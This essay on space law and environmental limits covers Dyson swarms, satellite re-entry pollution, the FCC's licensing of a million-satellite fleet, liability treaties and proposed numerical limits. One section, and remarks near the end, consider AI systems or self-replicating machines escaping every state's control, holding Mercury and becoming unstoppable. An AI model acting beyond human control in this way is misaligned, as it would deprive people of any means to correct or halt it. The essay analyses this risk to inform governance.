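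The comparison with fishing is weaker if one fleet takes every fish. A full Dyson swarm would leave no sunlight for anyone else's collectors, which is hard to reconcile with Article I and might count as appropriation by use. But this argument protects only other states' access to space, not their daylight. A swarm that covered half the sky around the Sun could block half of Earth's light and still leave plenty of room for rival collectors. An operator that shut out every rival but kept the path from the Sun to Earth clear would be more likely to violate Article II.

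Dismantling Mercury looks more like appropriation, because nothing would remain of the planet for others to use. Yet losing Mercury would do Earth almost no harm. The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes closer to addressing harm to Earth. It also applies to the other bodies of the solar system, and its members must avoid harming Earth's environment through extraterrestrial matter "or otherwise", which could include shade and heat. But fewer than 20 states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

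### Filling an orbit

Article II covers orbits. In 1976 a group of countries on the equator claimed the parts of geostationary orbit, in which a satellite stays over one spot on the ground, that lie above them. Other states rejected the claim, mainly because of Article II. Lawyers still dispute whether an operator that fills an orbit with satellites has appropriated it, even without claiming it.

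Those who think so point out that the article bars appropriation by "use or occupation" as well as by claim. Boley and Byers warned in 2021 that single companies were occupying orbits in practice. Some of the rings in SpaceX's sample layout for Starmind are so crowded that a second operator could hardly add satellites. SpaceX would also keep replacing satellites as they wore out, so its presence could last as long as the company did.

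On the other side, SpaceX told the FCC that it had never claimed priority over later systems or exclusive access to any orbital shell (a layer of orbits at about the same altitude). Blue Origin had asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's licence that the licence gives no right to particular shells. SpaceX called this a truism and objected only to being singled out. Every satellite keeps others out of its immediate path for a while, and if that were appropriation, states would have been breaking the treaty ever since they signed it.

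The second position is probably stronger today, since states have never treated crowding alone as a breach. It would weaken as orbits filled. If newcomers could enter a band only with the first operator's consent, that operator would have the main practical benefit of ownership. Even a strict reading of Article II would do little to limit pollution. Ten companies with 100,000 satellites each would be harder to accuse of appropriation than one company with a million, but they would put just as much metal into the atmosphere.

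### Due regard and matter from space

Article IX is the treaty's main environmental rule. States must act in space with "due regard" to the interests of other members and explore it in a way that avoids harmful contamination, including adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. If a state has reason to believe that a planned activity could harmfully interfere with other members' activities in space, it must consult them before going ahead.

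The clause on extraterrestrial matter reflects a fear that returning spacecraft might carry alien microbes, and it gives odd results when applied to industry. Alumina from a satellite built in Texas isn't extraterrestrial, but alumina from the satellites Musk wants to build out of lunar material would be. Dust from a collapsed Mercury swarm would clearly qualify. Shade and infrared light would not, because neither is matter. An operator could also argue that the clause covers only the study and exploration of space, and that generating power is neither.

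The duty to consult has a similar gap, since it protects only activities in space. Growing crops in sunlight is not a use of outer space in the sense the drafters meant, so a state that planned to block some of Earth's sunlight might not have to consult anyone about the effect on harvests. The duty of due regard is broader, but no court has ruled on what it requires. In December 2021 China told the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites, and it reminded the United States that states are responsible for their companies' activities in space. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision, and the complaint led to little further action.

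### Who pays for damage

Under Article VI, a state is responsible for what its companies do in space, just as it is for its own agencies, and it must authorise and continually supervise the companies' activities. Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage that a space object causes to other parties to the treaty if it launched the object, arranged the launch, or had the launch take place from its territory or facilities.

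Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. For damage in space, the claimant has to prove fault. Neither country is known to have made a claim after the Russian and American satellites collided in 2009. The convention does not cover damage to the launching state's own citizens, so Americans could not use it to claim against their government over Starmind.

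The best test of these rules came from Kosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that tracked ships by radar. It fell out of control and broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978, scattering radioactive debris along a path about 600 km long. Canadian and American teams searched the snow for months. Nobody was hurt, but the work cost Canada nearly C$14 million.

Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 on 23 January 1979, one day short of a year after the crash. The claim excluded costs Canada would have had anyway, such as regular salaries. The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, and doesn't mention the environment. Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without accepting that the convention required it to. The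 case therefore left open whether the cost of cleaning up pollution counts as damage. No other state is known to have made a formal claim under the convention in the next forty years.

Kosmos 954 was an easy case compared with the harms that industry in space could do:

| What a claimant must show | Kosmos 954 | Ozone loss from re-entries | Dimming by a swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose object it was | One satellite, which the Soviet Union acknowledged | Hundreds of thousands of satellites, perhaps from several states | Millions of collectors, perhaps from several states |
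| Damage that the convention covers | Contaminated land | Extra cases of skin cancer and eye disease | Failed harvests |
| A link from object to damage | Reactor debris on the ground | A statistical share of a global change | A measurable loss of light, then a model of its effect on weather |
| When it happened | A known day | Gradually, over decades | Gradually at first, then within a few years |

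Thinning the ozone layer by one percent increases the skin-burning ultraviolet light that gets through by slightly more than one percent. Doctors might eventually find the extra cancers in national statistics, but they couldn't tell which patients would have stayed healthy without the satellites. A claimant would also have to separate the damage done by re-entries from the damage done by old refrigerants, and one operator's re-entries from another's.

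Satellite measurements could prove that sunlight had fallen by half a percent. But to claim for a bad harvest, a state would have to show that the harvest would have been good that summer under normal sunlight. Lawyers also disagree on whether the convention covers indirect damage, or only damage an object does by hitting, burning or contaminating something. And compensation would come after the harm, so it would do little for people who had already lost daylight.

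### The duty not to harm other states

States also have duties that don't depend on a space treaty. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia drifted down a valley into the American state of Washington and damaged crops and trees. A tribunal set up by the two governments ruled in 1941 that no state may let fumes from its territory injure another's if the harm is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Canada had to pay compensation, and the tribunal limited the smelter's emissions. Investigators could trace the gas from one group of chimneys through one valley to the damaged fields.

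The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, dealt with a far more diffuse harm in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It found that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system and other parts of the environment. This duty includes regulating private companies, and it applies even when many countries together cause the harm. A country whose operators caused only a tenth of the dimming could not use its small share as an excuse.

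The opinion dealt with greenhouse gases, but the duty it describes could plausibly extend to shade, soot and waste heat. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction and control over satellites on its register, so the location of the machinery should not matter. This is probably the strongest rule now protecting an Earth that industry leaves alone. But a state only has to take proper care, not guarantee that no harm occurs. A state that wants compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its losses. Advisory opinions are also not binding, though they carry weight in later cases.

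### Two treaties that come close

The ENMOD Convention of 1977 prohibits states from deliberately manipulating natural processes, on Earth or in outer space, as a weapon that causes widespread, long-lasting or severe damage to another member. Its negotiators understood "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, so even a brief artificial winter would qualify. Deliberately darkening an enemy's country would be illegal, and steering an asteroid into it arguably would be too. But the ban applies only to military or other hostile use. An operator that dimmed the Sun to power computers, knowing that this would damage harvests, could say that it meant no harm.

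The Montreal Protocol controls the manufacture and sale of ozone-destroying chemicals regardless of intent, but only if they are on its list. The list does not include nitrogen oxides, soot or alumina, all of which rockets and re-entering satellites produce in flight, where there is no factory to inspect. The protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, contains a general duty to protect the ozone layer and names nitrogen oxides as a subject for research. Governments have amended the protocol before, most recently to add refrigerants that warm the climate but barely affect ozone. They could amend it again to cover re-entries if they agreed on what to measure.

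### How the United States reviewed a million satellites

The United States has to authorise and supervise Starmind under Article VI, and two agencies do most of that work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches, and the FCC licenses satellites because they use radio. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them, but it doesn't stop them from approving a harmful project.

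The FCC long presumed that satellite licences had no significant effect on the environment unless an objector showed otherwise. In November 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged it to reconsider. The FCC then approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites without a review (Fernholz, *The US says SpaceX can launch 7,500 more satellites*, 2022). A federal appeals court upheld the decision (Broadband Breakfast, *Court Upholds FCC Approval of Starlink's LEO Launch License*, 2024). SpaceX notes that the FCC had relied partly on two European studies, which found that burning satellites had negligible atmospheric effects compared with other human activities. The approved fleet was less than one percent of the size of Starmind.

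Jewett (2026) reports in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* that the FCC voted on 30 September 2026 to exempt space activities from these reviews. The Starmind order relied on this policy, which RBC-Ukraine dates to October.

The FCC gave its reasons in a draft published three weeks before the vote, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026). NEPA excludes activities whose effects fall entirely outside US jurisdiction. The FCC argues that the effects of satellites occur in outer space, which cannot be US territory because Article II prevents any state from owning it. SpaceX had cited the same article for the same purpose in March. The ban on appropriating space thus became a reason not to examine how industry there affects Earth.

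The draft also gives a separate reason: the FCC only assigns radio frequencies and sets some technical terms, while the company designs the satellite and decides how to dispose of it. The FCC considers its connection to any harm to the atmosphere too remote. It cites an August 2026 appeals court decision about American financing for a gas project in Mozambique, in which the judges held that indirect effects on the United States through carbon emissions were not enough to bring the project under NEPA.

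The Starmind order takes the same approach. It places launch emissions "outside of the Commission's purview" and calls the effects of satellites burning up "speculative and not supported in the record", as Daily Sabah quotes it.

Supporters see the exemption as a return to what Congress intended. TechFreedom's *FCC Should Declare NEPA Doesn't Apply to Outer Space Activities* points out that Congress passed NEPA a few months after the first Moon landing and could easily have mentioned space. The US Chamber of Commerce also welcomed the exemption. Its space policy director, Neal (2026), stresses in *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order* that the FCC's debris rules remain in force.

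In July 2026 the environmental groups DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER had asked the FCC to review all the proposed orbital data centres together, in their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). After the FCC issued the licence, Jan Hasselman of the legal group Earthjustice said that the law requires the agency to consider all the risks and that the agency had ignored it, according to Conley's *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026).

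*Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a precedent that supports the critics. In 1993 an appeals court applied NEPA to the burning of food waste at an American research station in Antarctica. The judges reasoned that officials had made the decision in the United States and that no other country's sovereignty was at stake, and both points are also true of orbit. Later courts have been more cautious about applying US law abroad. But in a 2025 decision that otherwise narrowed NEPA, the Supreme Court counted pollution that travels downwind or downstream among a project's own effects. Morgan Lewis suggests that challengers could compare the fallout from re-entry to such pollution.

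The FCC's argument about territory seems to be its weakest, because the exclusion applies only where effects fall "entirely" outside US jurisdiction, and metal from burning satellites would spread over every country, including the United States. Its argument about control is better, because another agency, the FAA, licenses launches. SpaceX had told the FCC that a review would be redundant because the FAA and others already carried one out. But the FAA may stop reviewing environmental effects too. In July 2026 it proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental laws, including NEPA, for launch and re-entry licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026).

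Satellite re-entry may go unreviewed. The FCC describes the FAA's responsibility as covering launches and "controlled, non-destructive re-entries", but these satellites are designed to burn up. The FCC is right that nobody has shown what a million satellites would do to the ozone layer, but a review is one way to find out.

In July 2026 the FCC also licensed Earendil-1, a test satellite with a steerable mirror that Reflect Orbital wants to use to light places on the ground at night. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) covers the satellite's radio and debris plan but treats the mirror as beyond the agency's authority. The FCC also declined to consider the tens of thousands of mirrors that might follow, because the company had applied for only one. By this reasoning, an American company building a Dyson swarm would need the FCC's permission for its collectors' radios but not for blocking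 sunlight. The president has told the Commerce Department to design an approval process for missions that no existing regulator covers, and that process could fill this gap.

A decision that is lawful under this American statute can still breach the United States' international duties. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess industrial projects that risk significant harm across a border. Skipping the assessment makes it harder for the United States to show that it took proper care. But another country would struggle to bring a case there, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

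### An AI system that answers to no state

Every rule so far works through a state. If a company runs an AI system under a government's licence, the law treats the system like any other machinery, and the government is responsible for it. This arrangement runs into difficulty when nobody can give the system orders.

A state that launched machines from Earth would remain liable for them even after losing control of them. The Soviet Union had also lost control of Kosmos 954, but that satellite did its damage only once. An AI system could keep doing damage that the launching state would owe money for but could not stop.

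Machines built in space might have no launching state at all. A state counts as a launching state if it launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. No state has territory on Mercury, and under Article II none can acquire any. A lawyer could argue that whichever state sent the first factory there is responsible for everything the factory's descendants make. That argument would be hard to sustain after several rounds of machines building machines without human involvement, and no treaty settles the question.

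Article II prohibits only *national* appropriation, which leaves a gap. Most lawyers think it also rules out private ownership of places in space, since a company's title is worth nothing unless a state recognises it, and no state may do so. That restrains a company that needs courts, banks and buyers, but it would not restrain an AI system that could hold Mercury by itself, because the system would not need anyone to recognise its title.

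Current international law also provides no way to put such a system on trial. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. People on a spared Earth could still bring a claim against the state that launched the first machines, but that state would also be losing sunlight.

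## What a promise to leave Earth alone would have to forbid

To keep Earth habitable, a promise not to take the planet would also have to limit what industry elsewhere does to it. The harms in the six cases all come from things people can measure or calculate, such as watts of sunlight, tonnes of metal or years in orbit, so the promise could set a numerical limit for each.

### Six clauses

No treaty contains such numbers. Those in the table are illustrative and apply to all builders together. Most of them allow industry to change a quantity by no more than about as much as nature does.

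| Clause | Limit for all builders together | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | Yearly average at most 0.1% below its natural level, and at most 0.5% missing from any band of wavelengths | The Sun's own variation, and the accuracy of instruments |
| Added infrared | 0.1 W/m², averaged over the globe | Earth's heat from sources other than sunlight, about 0.12 W/m² |
| Particles in the upper atmosphere | 10,000 tonnes of re-entering spacecraft and 1,000 tonnes of soot a year | The mass in NOAA's simulation, and the soot projected for 2029 |
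| Long-lived objects in orbit | 1,000 object-years from satellites that fail in any one year | Ten times the FCC's cap for a single fleet |
| Dust and rock | One tenth of the natural infall of dust and, at every size, of the natural rate of impacts | About 50 tonnes of dust a day, and a 1 km asteroid every 500,000 years |
| Moon and planets | The Moon's mass divided by its distance cubed within 1% of today's value, and Earth's orbit and tilt within their natural range for a million years | Tides, and calculations of future orbits |

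A lasting loss of 0.1% of sunlight would cool the surface by about 0.2 °C. *Reconstruction of annual solar irradiance over the last three millennia* (2026) finds that fifty-year averages of sunlight differed by at most 1.04 watts per square metre, or 0.08%, over those 3,000 years, so the 0.1% limit allows a permanent change slightly larger than any in the record. The limit applies to the yearly average because short dips matter much less. *Magnitudes and timescales of total solar irradiance variability* (Kopp, 2016) reports that large sunspots dimmed the Sun by 0.34% in October 2003, but changes that brief end before the climate can respond to them directly.

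The limit by wavelength is necessary because a small part of sunlight can matter a great deal. Ultraviolet light below 242 nanometres creates the ozone layer by splitting oxygen molecules, yet it makes up only about 0.13% of the Sun's output. A filter between the Sun and Earth could remove three-quarters of it and still leave total sunlight within 0.1% of normal. Builders could also replace visible light with an equal wattage of infrared, which would starve plants without changing the total. For the same reason, builders shouldn't be allowed to offset a loss of sunlight with added heat.

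An extra 0.1 watts per square metre of infrared would eventually warm Earth's surface by about 0.09 °C, including climate feedbacks. It would also nearly double the heat Earth gets from sources other than sunlight. Kopp (2025), in *Solar irradiance measurements*, puts that heat at 0.117 watts per square metre, most of it from the planet's interior. A swarm that radiated evenly in all directions would reach the 0.1-watt limit when it used 0.03% of the Sun's output.

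A limit of 10,000 tonnes of re-entries a year would allow 2,000 five-tonne satellites to burn up, compared with the 200,000 a year that Starmind would need to replace. Today's operators would still have plenty of room. SpaceX burned up 260 Starlink satellites in six months, according to Uko's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere*. At 0.8 tonnes each, that would be about 400 tonnes a year. Governments could raise the limit if measurements showed that larger amounts were harmless.

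Object-years are the number of dead satellites multiplied by the years each will stay in orbit. The FCC has capped several fleets at 100 object-years, according to Communications Daily's *Space Operators Tar Object-Years Approach on Orbital Debris as 'Simplistic'* (2024). Most operators who commented opposed the measure, but SpaceX defended it, according to Communications Daily's *FCC's Object-Years Cap, Aggregate Risk Approaches Lack Consensus* (2024). The think tank TechFreedom (2024) called it "rough but useful" and suggested also counting a satellite's mass, cross-section and orbit. That would improve the measure, since a dead five-tonne satellite is a much bigger hazard than a five-kilogram one.

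Starmind would break even a lenient version of this clause. If 2,000 satellites failed each year and each stayed in orbit for a century, every year of operation would add 200,000 object-years. At 550 km, where a dead satellite falls within a few years, the same number of failures would still add at least 6,000.

The limit on impacts allows miners to add a risk of one in five million a year that an asteroid a kilometre across hits Earth. If they steered a thousand of these past Earth each year, each one's chance of hitting would have to stay below two in ten billion. The clause on the Moon and planets would hardly affect anyone for a long time. It would probably allow the removal of Mercury and lunar mining on the scale Musk has proposed.

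### Results and conduct

A rule can require a result, such as 99.9% of natural sunlight reaching Earth, or it can restrict conduct, for example by keeping collectors out of the sunlight's path to Earth. A rule on results lets builders choose their own methods and covers harms that nobody foresaw. But it works only if people can tell who caused the harm and notice it while they can still reverse it.

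A rule on results can fail badly, as Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury swarm shows. If the builders spread their mirrors evenly and left no opening, Earth's loss of sunlight would pass 0.1% after 29.7 years. By then about a fifth of Mercury would be in space, most of it not yet made into mirrors. Even if digging stopped that day, the rock already on its way would eventually block nearly a fifth of Earth's sunlight unless the builders diverted it.

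To keep Earth's final loss of sunlight below 0.1%, the builders would have to stop digging shortly before year 25, when the mirrors in place blocked only about 0.0006%. The best instruments are accurate to 0.01%, so they couldn't detect a loss that small. So the rule would have to cover the rock leaving Mercury as well as the light reaching Earth.

Other clauses have the same problem. Ozone loss from re-entries would appear years after the launches that caused it, so a limit on tonnes is more useful than a limit on ozone loss. If the asteroid clause were a rule on results, the first clear breach would be an impact.

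Rules on conduct can apply before any harm occurs. Inspectors can calculate from a collector's orbit whether it will enter the clear path, and they can find out who owns it. Such rules fail when builders cause harm in a way the drafters didn't describe. Builders could keep every collector out of the clear path and still overheat Earth, and a ban on collectors wouldn't cover a cloud of fragments.

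A rule on conduct can also forbid harmless things. Most satellites in low Earth orbit pass between the Sun and Earth on every circuit, but even a million of them would block almost no sunlight. A workable ban on blocking sunlight would therefore have to allow small shadows.

Earth needs both kinds of rule. Builders would follow the rules on conduct from day to day, and measurements at Earth would show whether those rules were strict enough. If the sunlight reaching Earth dropped too far even though every collector stayed out of the clear path, builders would have to stop expanding until they knew why.

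### Dividing the limits among many builders

A Dyson swarm could arise without a single plan, from the growing energy demands of many independent groups, as *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out. A limit of 0.1% on how much each builder may dim Earth's sunlight would protect Earth only if there were one builder, because ten at the limit would together dim it by 1%.

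Radio engineers have faced a similar problem. Television and communication satellites in geostationary orbit share some frequencies with fleets of satellites in lower orbits, and the combined signals of several fleets can drown out those of the geostationary satellites. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, therefore limits the total interference from all the fleets. ITU's *Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023) explains that the limits for single fleets were calculated by dividing that total, assuming the equivalent of at most 3.5 fleets. Governments must meet regularly, for example once a year, to calculate the total interference and share the allowance fairly. If the total is too high, they must reduce it promptly.

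Most of this would work for sunlight too, but a fixed divisor would not. If each builder were allowed to dim Earth by 0.1% divided by 3.5, ten builders could together dim it by 0.29%. Each builder's share would have to shrink as newcomers arrived, or governments would have to reserve part of the total for them.

Governments would also have to decide who gets the shares of Earth's sunlight. Under a first-come system, companies have good reason to claim more than they can use. TechFreedom (2026) describes this incentive in the FCC's licensing of satellite fleets, where applying early brings protection from interference even if the applicant isn't ready to build. It regards deployment deadlines as the first defence against speculative applications. Shares of sunlight could likewise lapse if their holders didn't use them. Companies with the same owner would have to count as one builder, or an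 operator could collect several shares by splitting itself up.

The ITU's experience also shows how slowly shared limits come into force. A conference adopted the total limits in 2000. According to a paper for the 2023 conference, available from the ITU, governments still had no precise method for determining whether they had exceeded them. In April 2026 the satellite operator SES was still submitting ideas for one, in its *Proposals on aggregate epfd methodologies as required under Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2026). The resolution asks for an agreed method, preferably by July 2027, which would be 27 years after the limits were adopted. In that time, a Mercury swarm that began with one square kilometre of panels could use 2% of its raw material.

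The resolution bases its official total on satellites already operating. Governments may also calculate a total that includes planned satellites, but only for information. For a swarm, the planned total would have to be binding, because the rock already in space could block hundreds of times as much light as the finished mirrors.

In the United States, Communications Daily reports, some operators have also asked the FCC to judge the collision risk of each satellite rather than of a whole fleet, though others disagreed. The Secure World Foundation, which promotes the sustainable use of space, urged the FCC to require an analysis of cumulative collision risks before approving SpaceX's million satellites. That analysis would also have to cover other companies' fleets, because debris from one fleet can hit satellites in the others.

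### Checking the limits

The best measurements of total sunlight come from TSIS-1, a NASA instrument package on the International Space Station. Its accuracy is 0.01%, and its readings drift by at most about 0.001% a year, according to *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning VI* (2026), which uses its data. These are roughly the standards Kopp gives for detecting slow changes in the Sun that matter to the climate.

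A loss of 0.1% is ten times the instrument's accuracy, so it would be easy to measure. It would be harder to show that collectors had caused it, because the Sun's output varies by about as much over eleven years. Kopp reports that sunspots and bright magnetic regions explain 93% of the variation recorded by an earlier NASA instrument. If researchers subtracted these natural changes, a lasting loss of 0.1% would probably stand out within a few years.

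A second set of instruments, between the Sun and the swarm, would give a faster answer. They would measure sunlight before it reached the collectors, and comparing their readings with measurements near Earth would cancel out most of the Sun's own variation. They would need to face the same side of the Sun as Earth does, so several spacecraft would have to take turns. If each set of instruments were accurate to 0.01%, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 0.014%.

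Even this wouldn't be enough to check an individual builder. If ten builders shared the limit equally, each could block 0.01% of the sunlight, which is no more than the possible error. The instruments also couldn't pick out single collectors by the light they blocked. *Greg Kopp's TSI Page* shows that they clearly record the drop of about 0.1% when Venus crosses the Sun, but that the drop of about 0.004% when Mercury crosses is lost in the Sun's normal flicker. Inspectors would have to use telescopes to count the collectors and follow their orbits.

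Waste heat makes that easier. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report on finding alien technology, gives the change that a swarm makes to a star's brightness in the mid-infrared:

change = γ × (T* / T_waste)³ − α

Here α is the share of starlight the swarm blocks, γ is the share it gives off as waste heat, T* is the temperature of the star, and T_waste is the temperature of the radiators. If collectors at Mercury's distance block 0.01% of the Sun's light and radiate all of it at 530 K, the Sun dims by 0.01% in visible light but brightens by 13% in the mid-infrared.

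*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that a swarm's waste heat would be visible however the builders arranged the collectors. But observers on Earth would see less of it if the builders obeyed the heat clause and pointed their radiators away from the planet. Curtis and colleagues warn that the infrared an observer sees can understate how much energy such a system uses. Inspectors would therefore need telescopes far above and below the plane of Earth's orbit, where most of the heat would go.

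The heat clause would be fairly easy to check at Earth. Interplanetary dust naturally gives the planet about 0.00006 watts per square metre, by Kopp's figures, so infrared at the proposed limit would be nearly 1,800 times as strong. A telescope could block the Sun's disc and measure the glow around it.

All these checks need instruments in space, because changes in the atmosphere hide variations in sunlight smaller than 0.1% from instruments on the ground. The successor to TSIS-1 is due for launch in 2027, according to *TSIS-2*, a page by LASP, the Colorado laboratory that builds the instruments. People on a spared Earth would have to keep launching such satellites themselves or trust data from the industry they were checking.

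They would also need several independent instruments. One that began work in 2003 read about 0.35% lower than the others. Kopp writes that researchers at first blamed the new instrument, but stray light had made the older ones read too high. An operator accused of blocking 0.1% of Earth's sunlight could reasonably ask for more than one set of readings.

Much of the evidence about objects near Earth would come from their operators. SpaceX already sends the FCC a report every six months on the reliability and safety of its Starlink satellites (SpaceX, 2026). To enforce a shared limit, regulators would need the same information from every operator and a way to compare it with independent tracking.

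### Upkeep, dismantling and stopping in time

The rule has to cover failure as well as normal operation, because a builder could meet every limit for a century and then lose control of its swarm. Before adding collectors, a builder should have to show that, without steering, those already in place would stay out of the clear path and not collide with one another for longer than it would take to restore control or remove them. It could test this by switching off the steering in a small group, well away from the rest, and recording how they drifted.

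A full swarm at Mercury's distance would be hard to reconcile with this requirement because its collectors could start to collide before anyone could dismantle them. Builders would have to leave wider gaps, accept a smaller swarm or find a design that stays stable without steering.

Someone other than the operator would have to command the machines reserved for dismantling its collectors, because an operator that has lost control of them may have lost control of those machines too.

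The power to stop construction matters for the same reason. If builders had to halt automatically at half of any limit, counting material in transit, governments would have time to check disputed measurements before the harm occurred. The halt would have to work without the builders' consent, because they would otherwise have an incentive to dispute the measurements while their factories kept running.

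Compensation afterwards would be a poor substitute for prevention. The Soviet Union paid Canada more than three years after the Kosmos 954 crash, and that delay was acceptable because the land could still be cleaned up. In a year of darkness without new harvests, the world's grain stocks would last only about four months, and no later payment could bring back the species that died out.

### What the rule would cost the builders

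The sunlight clause would require giving up very little. Leaving an opening at Mercury's distance would sacrifice 14 millionths of the Sun's output and delay the swarm by less than an hour, not counting the resources needed for steering.

How much computing the builders would lose under the heat clause depends on how well they can aim their waste heat. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would have to cut the infrared reaching Earth to about 0.03% of what Earth would receive if the swarm radiated evenly. One-sided radiators might achieve this if little of their heat struck other collectors. Running them hotter to make up for the missing side would reduce computing by up to about 16%, roughly 10,000 times the loss from leaving an opening for sunlight. Builders with enough material could add radiators instead and lose almost no computing.

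Without aiming, builders could use only 0.03% of the Sun's output. If people on Earth accepted a looser limit of 1 °C of warming, the builders could still use only about 0.3%. A complete black shell that radiated equally in both directions would have to be 117 AU from the Sun, nearly four times as far away as Neptune, to stay within the stricter limit. Peters's partial sphere at 2.13 AU would exceed that limit a hundredfold.

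The limit on particles would restrict the industry that companies are planning now the most. If operators replaced five-tonne satellites every five years and burned up the old ones, the limit would allow about 10,000 across all fleets, or one percent of Starmind. Operators could fly more only if they made satellites last longer, recycled them in orbit or found another safe way to dispose of them. The limit on dead satellites would push operators to use lower orbits and make satellites much more reliable.

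The remaining clauses would be a small burden by comparison. Miners would have to send asteroids on slower or wider routes and leave 99% of the Moon in place, but they could get plenty of rock elsewhere in the solar system.

### A veto over the solar system

Builders could object that these limits would let people on one planet decide what happens everywhere else. Non-appropriation was supposed to separate Earth from the rest of the solar system, but a rule about heat would give people on Earth a say in the design of machines hundreds of millions of kilometres away.

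But a limit on harm would give Earth much less power than a right to refuse consent. In 1957 an international tribunal considered a French plan to divert water that flowed from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, into Spain. France intended to return the same amount of water to the river before it crossed the border. The tribunal held that France had to take Spain's interests into account but did not need its permission. Under a similar rule, builders around the Sun could use its energy as they liked, as long as Earth received its usual sunlight and little extra heat.

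The objection is stronger for builders who can't aim their heat, because the limit would rule out almost the entire swarm. They could still use 0.03% of the Sun's output, which is more than five billion times as much power as people use today. That would support an enormous industry, though builders who wanted all of the Sun's output would still find the limit too strict.

The limits could also become a veto if people on Earth could tighten them at will. To prevent that, both sides could agree on the limits in advance and change them only on published evidence and after a fixed notice period, so that builders would know what they could build. The particle limits would need revising more often than the others, because scientists know so little about the effects of large amounts of alumina.

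### Lamps and shields instead of natural conditions

Another objection is that Earth doesn't need natural sunlight, only suitable light and a suitable temperature. Lamps powered by the swarm could provide full daylight using nearly 5,000 times less of the Sun's output than an opening in the swarm at Mercury's distance would let through. A mirror between Earth and the swarm could block the swarm's infrared. If the result were the same, insisting on natural sunlight would seem wasteful.

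It would be hard to match sunlight with lamps, because they would have to reproduce the seasons, the length of the day and the whole spectrum, including the ultraviolet that maintains the ozone layer. Farmers could probably manage with a less exact match, but nobody knows which wild species could.

Equipment failure is the larger problem. If the lamps went out and the swarm sent no heat towards Earth, the air would cool by about 2 °C a day at first, and photosynthesis would stop at once. Whoever controlled the lamps would also have great power over everyone on Earth. Natural light through an opening in a free-flying swarm would be more secure, though not perfectly so, because the opening needs upkeep. Its operator could not darken Earth simply by switching something off, and in a well-spaced swarm the opening would take time to close.

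A shield against the swarm's heat might be acceptable if the swarm is small. If the shield failed when the swarm was using 3% of the Sun's output, the extra heat would warm the top hundred metres of the ocean by about 1 °C in the first year, which might leave time for repairs. With a complete swarm, the same failure would warm that water by about 30 °C in the first year. The rule could therefore allow shields as a backup but separately limit the heat that would reach Earth without them. Lamps could help in an emergency, but they shouldn't count towards meeting the sunlight clause.

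### Rivals who cheat

The hardest objection to answer is that builders who kept the limits would fall behind those who didn't, so the rule would slow down the considerate builders without protecting Earth. *Space Sustainability* describes the same problem with debris, where an operator pays the whole cost of its cleaner disposal while its competitors share the benefit.

Builders would be much more tempted to break some clauses than others. A builder that closed the opening for Earth's sunlight would gain less than an hour on its rivals, which is hardly enough to justify a conflict with them. Ignoring the heat clause could save a large part of the cost of radiators, and burning up old satellites is much cheaper than recycling them. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on heat and re-entries, where cheating would save money.

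Governments may also help their own companies exceed a shared limit. In January 2026 the FCC waived its limits on this kind of radio interference for SpaceX's operations inside the United States. A government can accept more interference on its own territory, but a swarm would dim sunlight for the whole planet, so the sunlight and heat clauses would have to forbid national waivers.

Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, since collectors glow in the infrared and the dismantling of a planet would be easy to see. Rival builders would also have their own reasons to report it. But detection helps only if someone can stop the cheat. While space industry still depends on rockets, chips or spare parts from Earth, as SpaceX's planned lunar factories would, governments could cut off its supplies. They would lose that power once the machines could copy themselves without help from Earth. Inspections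 and the means to halt construction would have to be in place before then, because nobody could force a builder stronger than all the others together to keep to the limits.
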